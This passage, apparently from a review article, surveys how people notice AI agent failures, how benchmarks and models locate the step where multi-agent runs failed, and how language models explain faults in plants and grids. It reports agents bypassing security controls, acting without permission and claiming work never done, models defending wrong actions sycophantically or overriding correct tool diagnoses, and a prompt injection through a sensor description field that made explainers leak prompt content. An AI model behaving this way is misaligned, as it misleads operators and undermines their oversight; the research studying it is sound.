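These shares describe complaints, mostly from coding communities, and don't measure how often agents fail. The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

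Users expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61 across the 23 categories). These included bypassing a security control, acting without permission and reporting work that the agent never did. Flattery and excessive agreement are visible in the reply itself, and most people who rated them had experienced them.

The ratings are users' expectations about written scenarios, and nobody tested whether the users would have caught any of these failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice. This doesn't show that experience makes people better at noticing failures, because someone who has overlooked a failure every time it happened will report never having experienced it.

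Users' memories were unreliable as well. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody in the survey mentioned it when asked to recall a failure from their own experience. So an operator who predicts errors from a tally of past ones, as in the refund example, should record each error when it happens.

### Which design proposals have evidence

These studies led to several proposals for better displays. Most have been tested only in combination with others or not at all.

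| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Show the agent's assumptions | Tested only as part of the specification displays |
| List what the agent did not find | Part of the interface in the third Microsoft study, not tested separately |
| Check the result against the user's requirements | Tested only as part of the specification displays, with ticks based on the agent's own claims |
| Link each claim to its evidence | Tested in HANSEL and, with other features, in the third Microsoft study; people worked faster, with no clear gain in catching errors |
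| Show what the agent inspected when it asks for approval | Proposed by Tang and colleagues, not tested in their study |
| Preview the whole task in a trial run, or group actions by goal | Proposed by Mittal and colleagues, not tested in their study |

The argument for showing assumptions is the strongest. A line such as "assumed the family does not live in Washington" reveals a missing action and names the alternative. Participants in the second study praised these lists, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, some participants were suspicious of short or empty lists because they thought assumptions were probably missing. A less careful reader might conclude that the agent had assumed nothing.

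A list of what the agent did not find would directly address the guessed ticket price. One participant in the second study preferred the specification because it alone showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays gave an impression of confidence. But such a list works only if the record reveals the failed search. In a finished product, a language model would have to write the lists of assumptions and gaps. People wrote them in the Microsoft studies, so those studies don't show how many a model would miss.

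A checklist of requirements gives the user a standard to compare the result with. If she sets the requirements before the agent starts, the agent can't choose an easier standard. Several participants wanted to edit the requirements and have the agent act on the changes, which the study's interface did not allow. But some requirements only become clear later. Three participants saw that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only.

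Who or what fills in a checklist matters more than the list itself. If the refund assistant fills in its own, it will tick "within the return period" because it has read the old holiday policy, and the operator may feel surer about a wrong refund than she would have without the list. Ordinary software can compare the order record with the current policy and show a red cross regardless of what the assistant wrote. The aquarium question has no order record to check, so someone still has to open the price page and look for the youth ticket.

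## Can debugging tools, or another language model, locate the step where an agent failed?

Someone who has found a wrong result still has to work out which step to repair. Debugging tools let people rerun an agent from the middle of its log, but neither of the two user studies below showed that these tools help people locate errors more accurately. The best current language models, when given the log, identify the exact step where the agent failed in about half of short failed runs and two-fifths of longer ones.

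### Where a failure shows and where it starts

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. An agent can carry on with wrong information, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. Suppose the shop replaces its refund assistant with a team of five agents, each with its own job. The log for the coffee machine looks like this:

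| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the delivery date and the returns period |
| 2 | Order agent | Reports that the machine arrived 45 days ago |
| 3 | Policy agent | Opens last winter's holiday policy and reports a returns period of 60 days |
| 4 | Checker | Confirms that 45 is less than 60 and approves the refund |
| 5 | Payment agent | Pays the customer 180 euros |

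The mistake was made at step 3, but the failure doesn't show until step 5, when the money leaves the account. The payment agent followed its instructions, and the checker's arithmetic was right.

Researchers call such a step the decisive error step. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it by a repair. They keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the agents continue from there. If the run now succeeds, the error at step t was decisive. When several steps meet this condition, the earliest one is the root cause:

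$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tilde{\tau}_t) = 1\,\}$$

Here τ̃ₜ is the run after a repair at step t, and Z is 1 if that run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Correcting the action at any one of steps 3, 4 or 5 would have prevented the refund, so t* = 3. Someone could still argue for step 1, because a plan that specified the *current* returns period might also have prevented the error.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the step at which failure became inevitable, and they take each agent's job into account. If the checker's job was to confirm that the policy was still in force, the team could have recovered until step 4, and the checker is responsible. Their expert annotators did not always agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, their first independent labels scored 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the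 step.

### How researchers score a diagnosis

Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a diagnosis names the right agent. Step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. Accuracy within a tolerance also accepts a step that is at most k places away:

$$\text{Acc}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left[\,|\hat{t}_i - t_i^*| \le k\,\right]$$

N is the number of runs, t̂ is the step that the diagnosis names, and 𝕀 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true. Setting k to 0 gives step-level accuracy. Suppose a model diagnoses four failed runs:

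| Run | Decisive step | Step named | Right agent | Right step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, policy agent | 3, policy agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3, policy agent | 4, checker | No | No | Yes |
| C | 2, order agent | 7, order agent | Yes | No | No |
| D | 1, planner | 5, payment agent | No | No | No |

Agent-level accuracy is 50%, step-level accuracy is 25%, and accuracy within one step is 50%. An operator who only wants to know which agent's instructions to review needs just the agent's name, but she needs the step to repair and retry the run. Allowing an error of one step is reasonable if she will read the neighbouring steps anyway, but it makes a correct answer much easier on short logs. In the five-step refund run, an allowance of one step around step 3 covers three of the five steps.

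### What debugging interfaces let a person do

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Epperson, Fourney and colleagues interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built agent teams. The developers saved each conversation, often 50 to 100 messages or more, as a single text file and read it afterwards. To test a fix, they had to restart the run from the beginning and wait. Because a model's output varies between runs, the original error did not always come back, so one successful run didn't prove that the fix had worked.

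The researchers built AGDebugger for this problem. It saves the state of every agent before each message. A user can pause the team, send a message to one agent, or edit an earlier message and restart from that point. A chart shows each restart as a new column beside the old run. In the refund case, the operator could change "60 days" to "30 days" in the policy agent's message and see what the checker does. The saved state is only approximate. For an agent that browses the web, AGDebugger stores the page address and scroll position, but it can't undo changes on the website's servers.

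The user study had two parts, both based on failed runs by a team of five agents. In one run, the agents were asked how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. They exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer. Participants found that the browsing agent had misread a table of statistics, that the coordinating agent had not told it to sort the table, and that the agents tended to fall back on a famous player.

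In the first part, six people each diagnosed two runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a version that lacked the restart function and the chart. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about 10 reading before their first edit. Epperson and colleagues report that the error descriptions were equally good with both versions, although five of the six participants preferred the full one.

In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. They mostly gave more detailed instructions, simplified a task or changed the plan. Two of the eight succeeded. Participants rated the restart function 4.9 out of 5 and said it helped them understand the agents, but that benefit is self-reported, and this part of the study had no comparison tool.

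XAgen is a tool for people with less technical knowledge. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational company, including seven developers and two specialists from other fields with little AI expertise. One said that agents keep going "even though nothing went right", and another sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix. XAgen turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. Users can mark a faulty output with a comment, change an agent's instructions and run the workflow again. A language model also scores each task's output against the task's goal and the users' comments, and the flowchart shows these scores.

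Eight people tried XAgen on two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up badly, one for designing a web page and one for writing an overview of earlier research. They also worked with raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool, but rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best. The evidence that XAgen helps people locate failures is limited to these participants' opinions, because the researchers did not measure how quickly or accurately anyone found a fault, leaving both to future work.

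Some participants copied the judging model's reasons into their new instructions. One participant called the model's feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". The study did not check whether those reasons were correct, and a thorough explanation of the wrong step could lead someone to rewrite instructions that were working.

### Asking a language model for the step

In automated failure attribution, a model reads the log of a failed run and names the responsible agent and step. It can read the whole log at once, judge the steps one at a time, or repeatedly split the log and choose the half that contains the error.

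Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, made locating the step where an agent failed a standard test. It has 184 failed runs in two parts. Runs in the first part, by automatically generated agent teams, average about 9 steps, and runs in the second, by hand-crafted systems, average about 29. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the benchmark's original results included step-level accuracies of 25.5% on the first part and 8.8% on the second.

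Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, repeated the test with current models. These are their results for the commercial models and, in the last row, the range for seven small open ones:

| Model | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
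| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Open models, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | 24–41% | 8–22% | 18–61% | 0–11% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not rise consistently with a model's size or capability. That holds among the small models, where a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters beat its 1.5-billion version on the short runs. But every commercial model did far better than every small one at naming the step, so the table does not show that capability is irrelevant. The order among the commercial models means little because the percentages are based on only 28 long runs, and a single run separates 36% from 39%.

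The small models' activations contained more information about which step was decisive than their answers did. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict whether each step was the decisive one. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the step in 48% of the short runs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14%. The probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted model had none, so this gap does not mean that the model knew the answer and withheld it. Asking commercial models directly gave the best results, 52% on the short runs and 39% on the long ones, compared with 48% and 29% for the best probes. Some commercial models scored below the best probes.

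Models do better on the coarser question of whether the agent or a defect in the task caused a failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested this question on failed programming tasks. The best judge, which could run code and tests, had an agreement score with people of 0.83, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between people. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task. An operator could ask this question first, because a defective task needs a different repair from a faulty agent.

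### Labels made afterwards and errors planted on purpose

In *Who&When*, people read each failed run and decided which step caused the failure. *Who&When Pro* (Jin and colleagues) instead replayed successful runs exactly up to some step and inserted an error there. It kept a run only if the error changed the outcome from success to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the location of the error is known.

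Scores can be much higher on planted errors than on natural failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by how likely each is to be the decisive one. It found the exact step in 88.5% of runs with planted errors and in 27.1% of natural failures from TraceElephant, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. In each case, they had trained it on other runs from the same benchmark.

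The length of the runs explains part of the gap. Runs with planted errors had about six entries each, while runs that failed naturally had about 27, so random guessing scored 31% on the planted errors and 9% on the natural ones. Planted errors may also look different from natural ones. When Duan and colleagues hid the words that carried the content, the program still scored 86.8%, which suggests that it could often recognise an inserted step without knowing what the task was about. On agent systems absent from its training, it found 49.0% of the planted errors, about the same as always naming the last step (49.4%).

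Another benchmark, ALFAgent, contained an even simpler clue, the point where the agent's reasoning stopped. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that models trained on the benchmark's labels learned to use this clue and scored 99.7% to 100%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added more reasoning about the task after that point.

These results also affect how much a team can infer from a vendor's claim of 90% accuracy. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excluded the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro from its tests because attribution on them was "nearly saturated". A high score on such runs, where the errors were planted, is weak evidence that a tool can locate a naturally occurring error in a long log.

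### What a rule that reads nothing can achieve

Naagarajan and Streif compared diagnosis methods with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. They used failures from simulated airline and retail customer service, which is close to the refund assistant's work. On three sets of runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and no method they tried on those sets did better.

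This happens because of how the failures are labeled. In most of them, the agent gave up without doing anything harmful, for instance by handing the customer to a human. No single step made success impossible, so the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A judging model tends to look for an earlier cause. When the researchers told one model that the give-up point counted as decisive, its score on one airline set rose from 41% to 85%.

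Naagarajan and Streif also looked for decisive steps that they could verify by replay, meaning the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 11% of failures (66 of 596) had such a step, with 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks. Among the failures that had one, the last-step rule did little better than chance. By this definition, the decisive step in the refund run would be the payment at step 5, assuming the shop can't recall the money, so three reasonable definitions can give three different steps for the same log.

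A fairer score subtracts what the best fixed rule would achieve:

$$L = \text{Acc} - A_{\text{pos}}$$

A method's lift is its step-level accuracy minus the accuracy of always naming the best fixed position. On the short runs in Who&When, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time. A method that scores 52% has a lift of 36 points, so it must be using information in the log. On the long runs, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, which is better than the 8.8% from 2025.

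### What a complete trace adds

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and documents it received. In the refund run, such a log would contain the policy agent's message "60 days" but not the old policy it was based on, so nobody could tell from the log whether the agent opened the wrong document or misread the right one. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone.

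Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three agent systems and includes each agent's inputs, the tool results and the design of the system. In the main test, an agent searched the trace for the error and knew what the correct result would have been:

| What the judging agent could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
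| Complete trace, with the option to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

The paper's reported gain of 76% is relative. Complete traces raised accuracy in locating the failed step from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 percentage points, and rerunning added another three. Accuracy with complete traces fell to 26% when the correct result was not available for comparison. Operators often don't have the correct result and may know only that something looks wrong.

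Early errors were the hardest to find. In one system, Magentic-One, the judge found the right step for 8% of errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Most of that system's failures began early, with its first plans and assignments. A late error often leaves a visible trace, such as a tool returning an error, while a bad plan can look sensible until several agents have followed it.

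### Graphs, hypotheses and trained models

The simplest method is to give a language model the agent's log and ask it which step caused the failure. Other methods try to separate the original error from its later effects.

A dependency graph records which steps used the results of which others. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a graph from the log, then works backwards from the failure. In the refund run, it would go from the payment to the checker, then to the two reports the checker used. The order record confirms the delivery date, which leaves the policy agent's report as the possible source of the error. This result depends on the graph being right. If the graph misses the link between steps 3 and 4, the search ends at the checker.

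Other methods form hypotheses and test them. With TraceElephant's rerunning option, for example, the judge proposes steps where the agent may have failed, then reruns the system from those steps with a change. Rerunning improved accuracy by three percentage points, or about seven more correct diagnoses in 220 runs. The version tested mostly repeated single steps, so longer reruns might help more.

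Some models are trained on labelled failures to locate the step where an agent failed. AgenTracer, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on replayed runs and planted errors. On Who&When, it beat two much larger models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18%. ReCast, which learns from another model's activations, beat the best competing method in its tests by 5.7 points on the short Who&When runs and 9.2 points on the long ones.

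Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the samples and prompts differ. Duan and colleagues ran several methods on the same two sets of natural failures, TraceElephant and 126 short runs from Who&When. The Who&When runs come from the version used by *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching agent failures before, during and after a run.

| Method | TraceElephant, right step | CatchBench, right step | CatchBench, right step among top three |
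|---|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute (trained on words and parts of words) | 27% | 37% | 78% |
| ASCon (trained on agents and steps together) | 19% | 35% | 73% |
| StepFinder (trained on the sequence of steps) | 11% | 17% | 48% |
| GRADE (ranks steps by how the run executed) | 9% | 21% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, asked directly | 24% | 18% | 53% |
| Keyword match with the task | 8% | 13% | 66% |
| Random choice | 9% | 12% | 35% |

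Training helped, but not reliably. On TraceElephant, an untrained and fairly old Qwen model came within about three points of the best trained method and beat the other two. In Zheng and colleagues' test, current commercial models without special training scored 43% to 52% on short Who&When runs, though on a smaller sample. A team with few labelled failures of its own would probably do best to start by giving a strong general model the complete trace and asking it to find the failed step.

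### Using a diagnosis that is often wrong

Every method so far starts from a run already known to have failed. Finding such runs is a separate problem. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a model whether each customer-service run had succeeded, it called 99% of them failures. Their detector, which compares an agent's activations with those from successful runs, ranked runs better than the model did. But if 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the successful ones, it flags about 95 successful runs and about 32 failed ones. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs a person reviews first.

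A named step deserves the same treatment. The operator should ask for the three most likely steps instead of one, since the short list in the CatchBench test contained the error more than twice as often as the first choice did. She can then test each candidate by repairing it, much as editing a prompt exposed the causes of odd answers in the CHIVE study:

1. She works on a copy of the agent team that cannot make payments.
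2. She reruns the team from the suspected step without changing anything, perhaps ten times, to see how often the error returns by itself.
3. She corrects the output of that step and reruns the rest equally often.
4. If the error disappears, she tests the earlier steps that supplied information to this one.

The last check matters because changing a later step can also prevent a failure that began earlier. Suppose the judging model identifies the checker as the step that failed. When the operator makes the checker refuse, the refund stops in all ten reruns, and the diagnosis seems right. But correcting the policy agent's earlier report from 60 days to 30 also stops the refund. If the operator changed only the checker's instructions, the policy agent would still tell the next customer that they have 60 days to return a kettle.

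The repair must also be something the agent could have done with the information and tools it had. Telling the planner to refuse this particular refund would work every time but wouldn't show what caused the failure.

If correcting one step at a time doesn't help, the run may contain several errors. Of the 143 traces Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81% had more than one marked error, with an average of four. The agent may also have failed by leaving something out, but asking a tool or model for the faulty step will usually still return a step.

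## Can a language model explain faults in another machine to the person running it?

A language model that reads an agent's log and identifies the faulty step is explaining a system other than itself. Engineers are now testing whether language models can also explain faults in power plants, electricity grids and other machines. In a demonstration at a sodium test facility, a language model correctly reported a diagnostic tool's finding and answered a follow-up question about it. In other tests, language models repeated false readings without comment or overrode correct diagnoses. None of the experiments below measured whether working operators made better decisions with the explanations.

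### What the language model can add and corrupt

A separate system controls or monitors the machine, and the language model turns that system's output into sentences and answers the operator's questions. For example, if a monitoring program reports "F6" and a list of five failed checks, the language model can tell the operator that the thermometer at a heat exchanger's hot outlet is probably faulty. It can also explain why the pump isn't the likely cause if the operator asks, whereas prepared messages cover only the questions that someone anticipated.

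A language model's explanation of a fault in another machine can be easier to check than its account of itself, because a monitoring program can keep an explicit record of the checks it ran. But the information passes from the machine to a sensor, then to the monitoring program, and then through the language model to the operator. If the sensor is wrong, an explanation can agree with the monitoring program and still be false about the machine. The language model can also misreport the program's finding, defend a bad decision or replace a correct diagnosis with its own.

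### One question through the Argonne system

Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, describe a design from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A tool called PRO-AID finds the fault by comparing sensor readings with equations from physics. One group of equations covers a heat exchanger in which hot liquid sodium, on its way to a filter, warms the cooler sodium coming back. If the two flows are equal and no heat escapes, the hot side should cool by as much as the cold side warms. A simplified version of the check is:

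$$r = (T_{\text{hot,in}} - T_{\text{hot,out}}) - (T_{\text{cold,out}} - T_{\text{cold,in}})$$

T is a temperature, and r is the residual, the amount by which the readings deviate from the rule. Suppose the hot side cools from 300 to 200 °C and the cold side warms from 150 to 250 °C. Then r = 100 − 100 = 0. If the thermometer at the hot outlet wrongly reads 210 °C, r = 90 − 100 = −10. The nonzero residual means that at least one sensor or component must be faulty.

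One residual can't show which sensor is wrong, so PRO-AID calculates several from different sets of sensors. It then looks for the fault that would affect all of the nonzero residuals and none of the others.

In the demonstration, staff added 10 °C to the readings of TC 117, the thermometer at the hot outlet. About a minute later, residuals 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 reacted. A question then passed through the system like this:

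1. PRO-AID matches the pattern of residuals to fault F6, a faulty TC 117.
2. A "symbolic engine", an ordinary Python program, stores which sensors, residuals and faults are connected. It selects the relevant information for GPT-4, which could take in only about 12 pages of text.
3. The user asks why the system ruled out the other faults.
4. GPT-4 answers that each fault has its own pattern, and that F1 to F4 and F7 to F9 would have triggered different residuals.

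The answer is correct but incomplete. It gives the user little to check and omits F5, and the paper's text gives no reason for the omission.

GPT-4 could have used its earlier list of the active residuals to give a better answer, one that an operator could follow and test. Residuals 3, 5 and 6 repeat one of the checks, each with a different thermometer replaced by a value calculated from other readings. The disagreement remained all three times, which suggests that none of those thermometers caused it. Residual 4 did not react, and its place in the series suggests that it is the version that replaces TC 117.

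GPT-4 also judged the readings of single sensors, correctly calling TC 117 abnormal and another thermometer, TC 119, normal. But it mentioned a rising average and a rising spread for both, and distinguished them mainly by how sudden the change was. An operator without training in statistics would have to take the conclusion on trust.

The demonstration consists of one planted fault and four printed answers, so it provides no error rate. The symbolic engine controls what information GPT-4 receives, but the paper describes no step that checks the finished sentences against that information. A press release quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* nevertheless claims that constraining the model's output "acts to eliminate hallucinations" (invented statements).

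### When the language model overrules the tool

A designer can also let the language model weigh a tool's diagnosis against the sensor data and give the final answer. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested this on simulated faults in a chemical plant. Seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each diagnosed 150 simulated runs, choosing from six possible answers. The diagnostic tool was a simple statistical classifier.

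| Source of the final diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model that also sees the tool's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Tool alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between the tool and the unaided model | 92.8% |

The tool's diagnosis helped the models, but the tool alone was still 5.9 percentage points more accurate than the models with its diagnosis (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). The models did not adopt the tool's correction in 140 of the 295 diagnoses where the unaided model was wrong and the tool was right. They adopted the tool's error less often, in 15 of the 99 diagnoses where the unaided model was right and the tool was wrong.

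The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the gap, because it described the tool's diagnosis as a prior expectation rather than as physical evidence. However, the gap remained when Kim told the models to decide between the two sources. Kim also required the tool to make enough mistakes for the comparison to be informative, so the results don't show what would happen with a nearly perfect tool.

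An interface can limit the damage by displaying the tool's diagnosis unchanged beside the language model's text. An operator who sees only the text may never learn that the tool's diagnosis was different.

### False readings in an energy grid

Even a language model that reports the other system's state correctly may repeat a false reading. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, attached language models to a program that estimates German electricity demand hour by hour and adjusts generation. At each step, the language model received the program's old and new estimates, the latest reading, a forecast and the chosen action. It then wrote one sentence explaining the action. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini, and the researchers tried to trigger three kinds of failure:

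| Proposed failure | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-drift blindness: the explanation repeats a false estimate | 600 megawatts added to each demand reading for ten steps | None of 30 explanations flagged a problem |
| Sycophantic rationalisation: the explanation defends a wrong action | A request to explain a wrong action, presented as a deliberate choice | 16 of 20 explanations by GPT-4o, 16 of 20 by Claude and 19 of 20 by Gemini defended it |
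| Prompt injection: the explainer obeys text hidden in the data | Attack text in the field that names a reading's source | All three models leaked information from the prompt; other attacks had mixed results |

The program weighs each new reading against what it expected, so its estimate drifted by at most 490 megawatts of the 600-megawatt error. At one step, the false reading was 52,780 megawatts and the true value was 52,180. GPT-4o wrote that demand was edging above the forecast and described the program's action as routine, which matched the program's state but was wrong about the grid.

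The refund operator could check the shop's returns page, but a grid operator needs an independent measurement of demand, and rewording the explanation can't provide one.

Raval and colleagues consider this their strongest result, but they warn that it covers only one size of error. The false readings were about 1% too high, and the program's estimates are normally off by 403 megawatts. The language models received one step at a time, and the researchers prompted them to focus on practical implications, "not the math". The researchers also did not compare the models with a simple statistical alarm. If the alarm had also missed the change, we could conclude little about language models from this result.

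GPT-4o did better in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), where it worked as an operator's assistant and correctly flagged inconsistent readings such as negative flow rates. A negative flow rate can look wrong on its own, but a demand of 52,780 megawatts is plausible. A language model may therefore help catch readings that look wrong, alongside a numerical check for slow drift.

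The rationalisation result needs more caution. An action counted as wrong if it moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand and the program's own planner had a better option. These actions were tiny, at most 5 megawatts on a grid of about 50,000. The explanations quoted the right figures but presented the action as saving costs or smoothing demand. The prompt asked why the program had chosen the action, so the models were partly following instructions.

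The researchers did not test a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data, so it is unclear how much the prompt mattered. They also wrote down their definition of a wrong action after the experiment, and their records don't show how they picked the 20 cases. The rates of 80% to 95% therefore don't show how often a language model would defend bad decisions in everyday use.

The injection test is the weakest of the three. The paper says in one place that an attack had to succeed in most attempts and in another that each combination was tried only once, and some results differ between its table and its chart. The test does identify a route of attack that a plant's security staff might overlook, in which anyone who can write to a sensor's description field may be able to influence the explanation.

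Raval and colleagues propose several remedies but did not test any of them. These include an independent demand estimate and prompting the model to assess the action instead of explaining it.

### Explaining this failure or a familiar one

A language model may have learned a lot about how a certain kind of machine usually fails. That knowledge helps with ordinary faults, but it could also lead the model to give the textbook cause when the actual cause is different. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues looked for this problem in explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to earn rewards.

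In the game Lunar Lander, an agent has to land a craft without tipping it over. One failure ended with the craft's tilt growing from 29 to 118 degrees within 50 steps. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 received the log of each failure and explained why the agent had failed. For 44 failures, the researchers then removed the game's name from the prompt, reversed the description of the craft's state, and asked again. A model that worked only from the log should have explained the failures about equally well both times.

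Explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct when the game was disguised, while those by DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. This suggests that the first two had relied partly on information about the game from their training. But the game's name may also have provided information they legitimately needed, such as what counts as a good landing. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, against a human-written answer. One of the researchers reviewed the grades.

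The disguised explanations by GPT-5 and Llama scored as well as before or better on the other measures, such as helpfulness and coherence. A reader who judged them by how clear and useful they seemed would not have noticed that they had become less correct.

When Suntharamoorthy and colleagues added the official documentation to the prompt, in this game and a simpler one, the explanations scored lower overall. They became longer and followed the instructions less closely, while their correctness changed little on average. Only the explanations from Llama 3.2, the smallest model, became more correct. Plant operators who want to know whether a model is reading their logs could repeat the disguise test on their own past faults, including some with unusual causes.

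### Chatting with an explanation method

A designer can also limit the language model to choosing a calculation, instead of letting it write the explanation. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat tool of this kind for examining language models. One of its calculations is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output.

Suppose a user asks for the feature attributions of example 42. The language model translates the question into a short command that names the example and the method. Ordinary software runs the calculation, and a prepared template turns the result into a sentence. The language model can't embellish the scores, because it doesn't write that sentence.

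The model can still choose the wrong command. The best of five models translated 105 of 119 test questions exactly (88%). For the other 14, a user might have received a correct answer to a question she hadn't asked. Showing her the command before the result would let her notice the mismatch.

The same chat window also offers explanations that the language model writes freely about its own answers. These have all the weaknesses of self-explanations, and a user has to notice which kind of explanation she is reading. Wang and colleagues left testing the tool with users to future work.

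### Attributions retold as prose

Because attribution scores are hard to read, some tools have a language model turn them into a few lines of prose. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether such narratives improve decisions. They used a program that predicts a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, splits each prediction into contributions that add up exactly:

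$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

f(x) is the prediction, φ₀ is a starting value that is the same for every week, and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. Suppose the starting value is 160 kilowatt-hours. High use last week adds 30, the winter date adds 12 and a holiday subtracts 2, which gives a prediction of 200. A narrative might say that the forecast is high mainly because the household used a lot of electricity last week.

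GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also acted as the judges who used them. The judges always had the program's inputs and SHAP scores, so the experiments measured what the prose added:

| Judge's task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
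| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error in a new week after seeing five examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast from sound data is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise that a forecast from corrupted data is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences was statistically significant, although the experiments were too small to rule out moderate gains. In the second experiment, the researchers also gave the judges narratives written for a different week. The judges' accuracy with these was 45.8%, close to their accuracy with the right narratives, so they seem to have gained little from the narratives' content.

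The paper's claim that the mere presence of text raised the judges' confidence rests on small differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance.

To corrupt the data, the researchers made past electricity use look too low in winter and too high in summer. The forecasts and SHAP scores were based on these false inputs, and the narratives described them as if nothing were odd. As in the energy-grid study, the explanation was faithful to a system that had received bad data.

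Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the narratives reduced the judges' ability to flag unreliable forecasts. However, their figures suggest that the narratives made judges more trusting of forecasts in general, roughly tripling the odds that a judge would call a forecast reliable, whether the data were sound or corrupted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 weeks are corrupted. At the published rates, judges without narratives would flag 30 corrupted weeks and 45 sound ones, while judges with narratives would flag 15 of each. A flag would be slightly more likely to be right, but judges would catch only half as many corrupted weeks. The researchers suggest displaying a separate statistical warning about unusual inputs before the narrative.

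All the judges were language models. Hong and Roth found that model judges often disagree with people, so people might react to these narratives more strongly than the models did, or hardly at all.

### Tests with operators

Argonne National Laboratory says on its PRO-AID page that nuclear plant operators have used the tool in studies on a full-scope plant simulator, but it doesn't say whether those studies included the language model. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025), which describes another nuclear project, evaluates how well the project's software built a model of the plant's systems and interpreted users' questions. Both steps have to work, but success at them doesn't show that an operator would act correctly on the answers.

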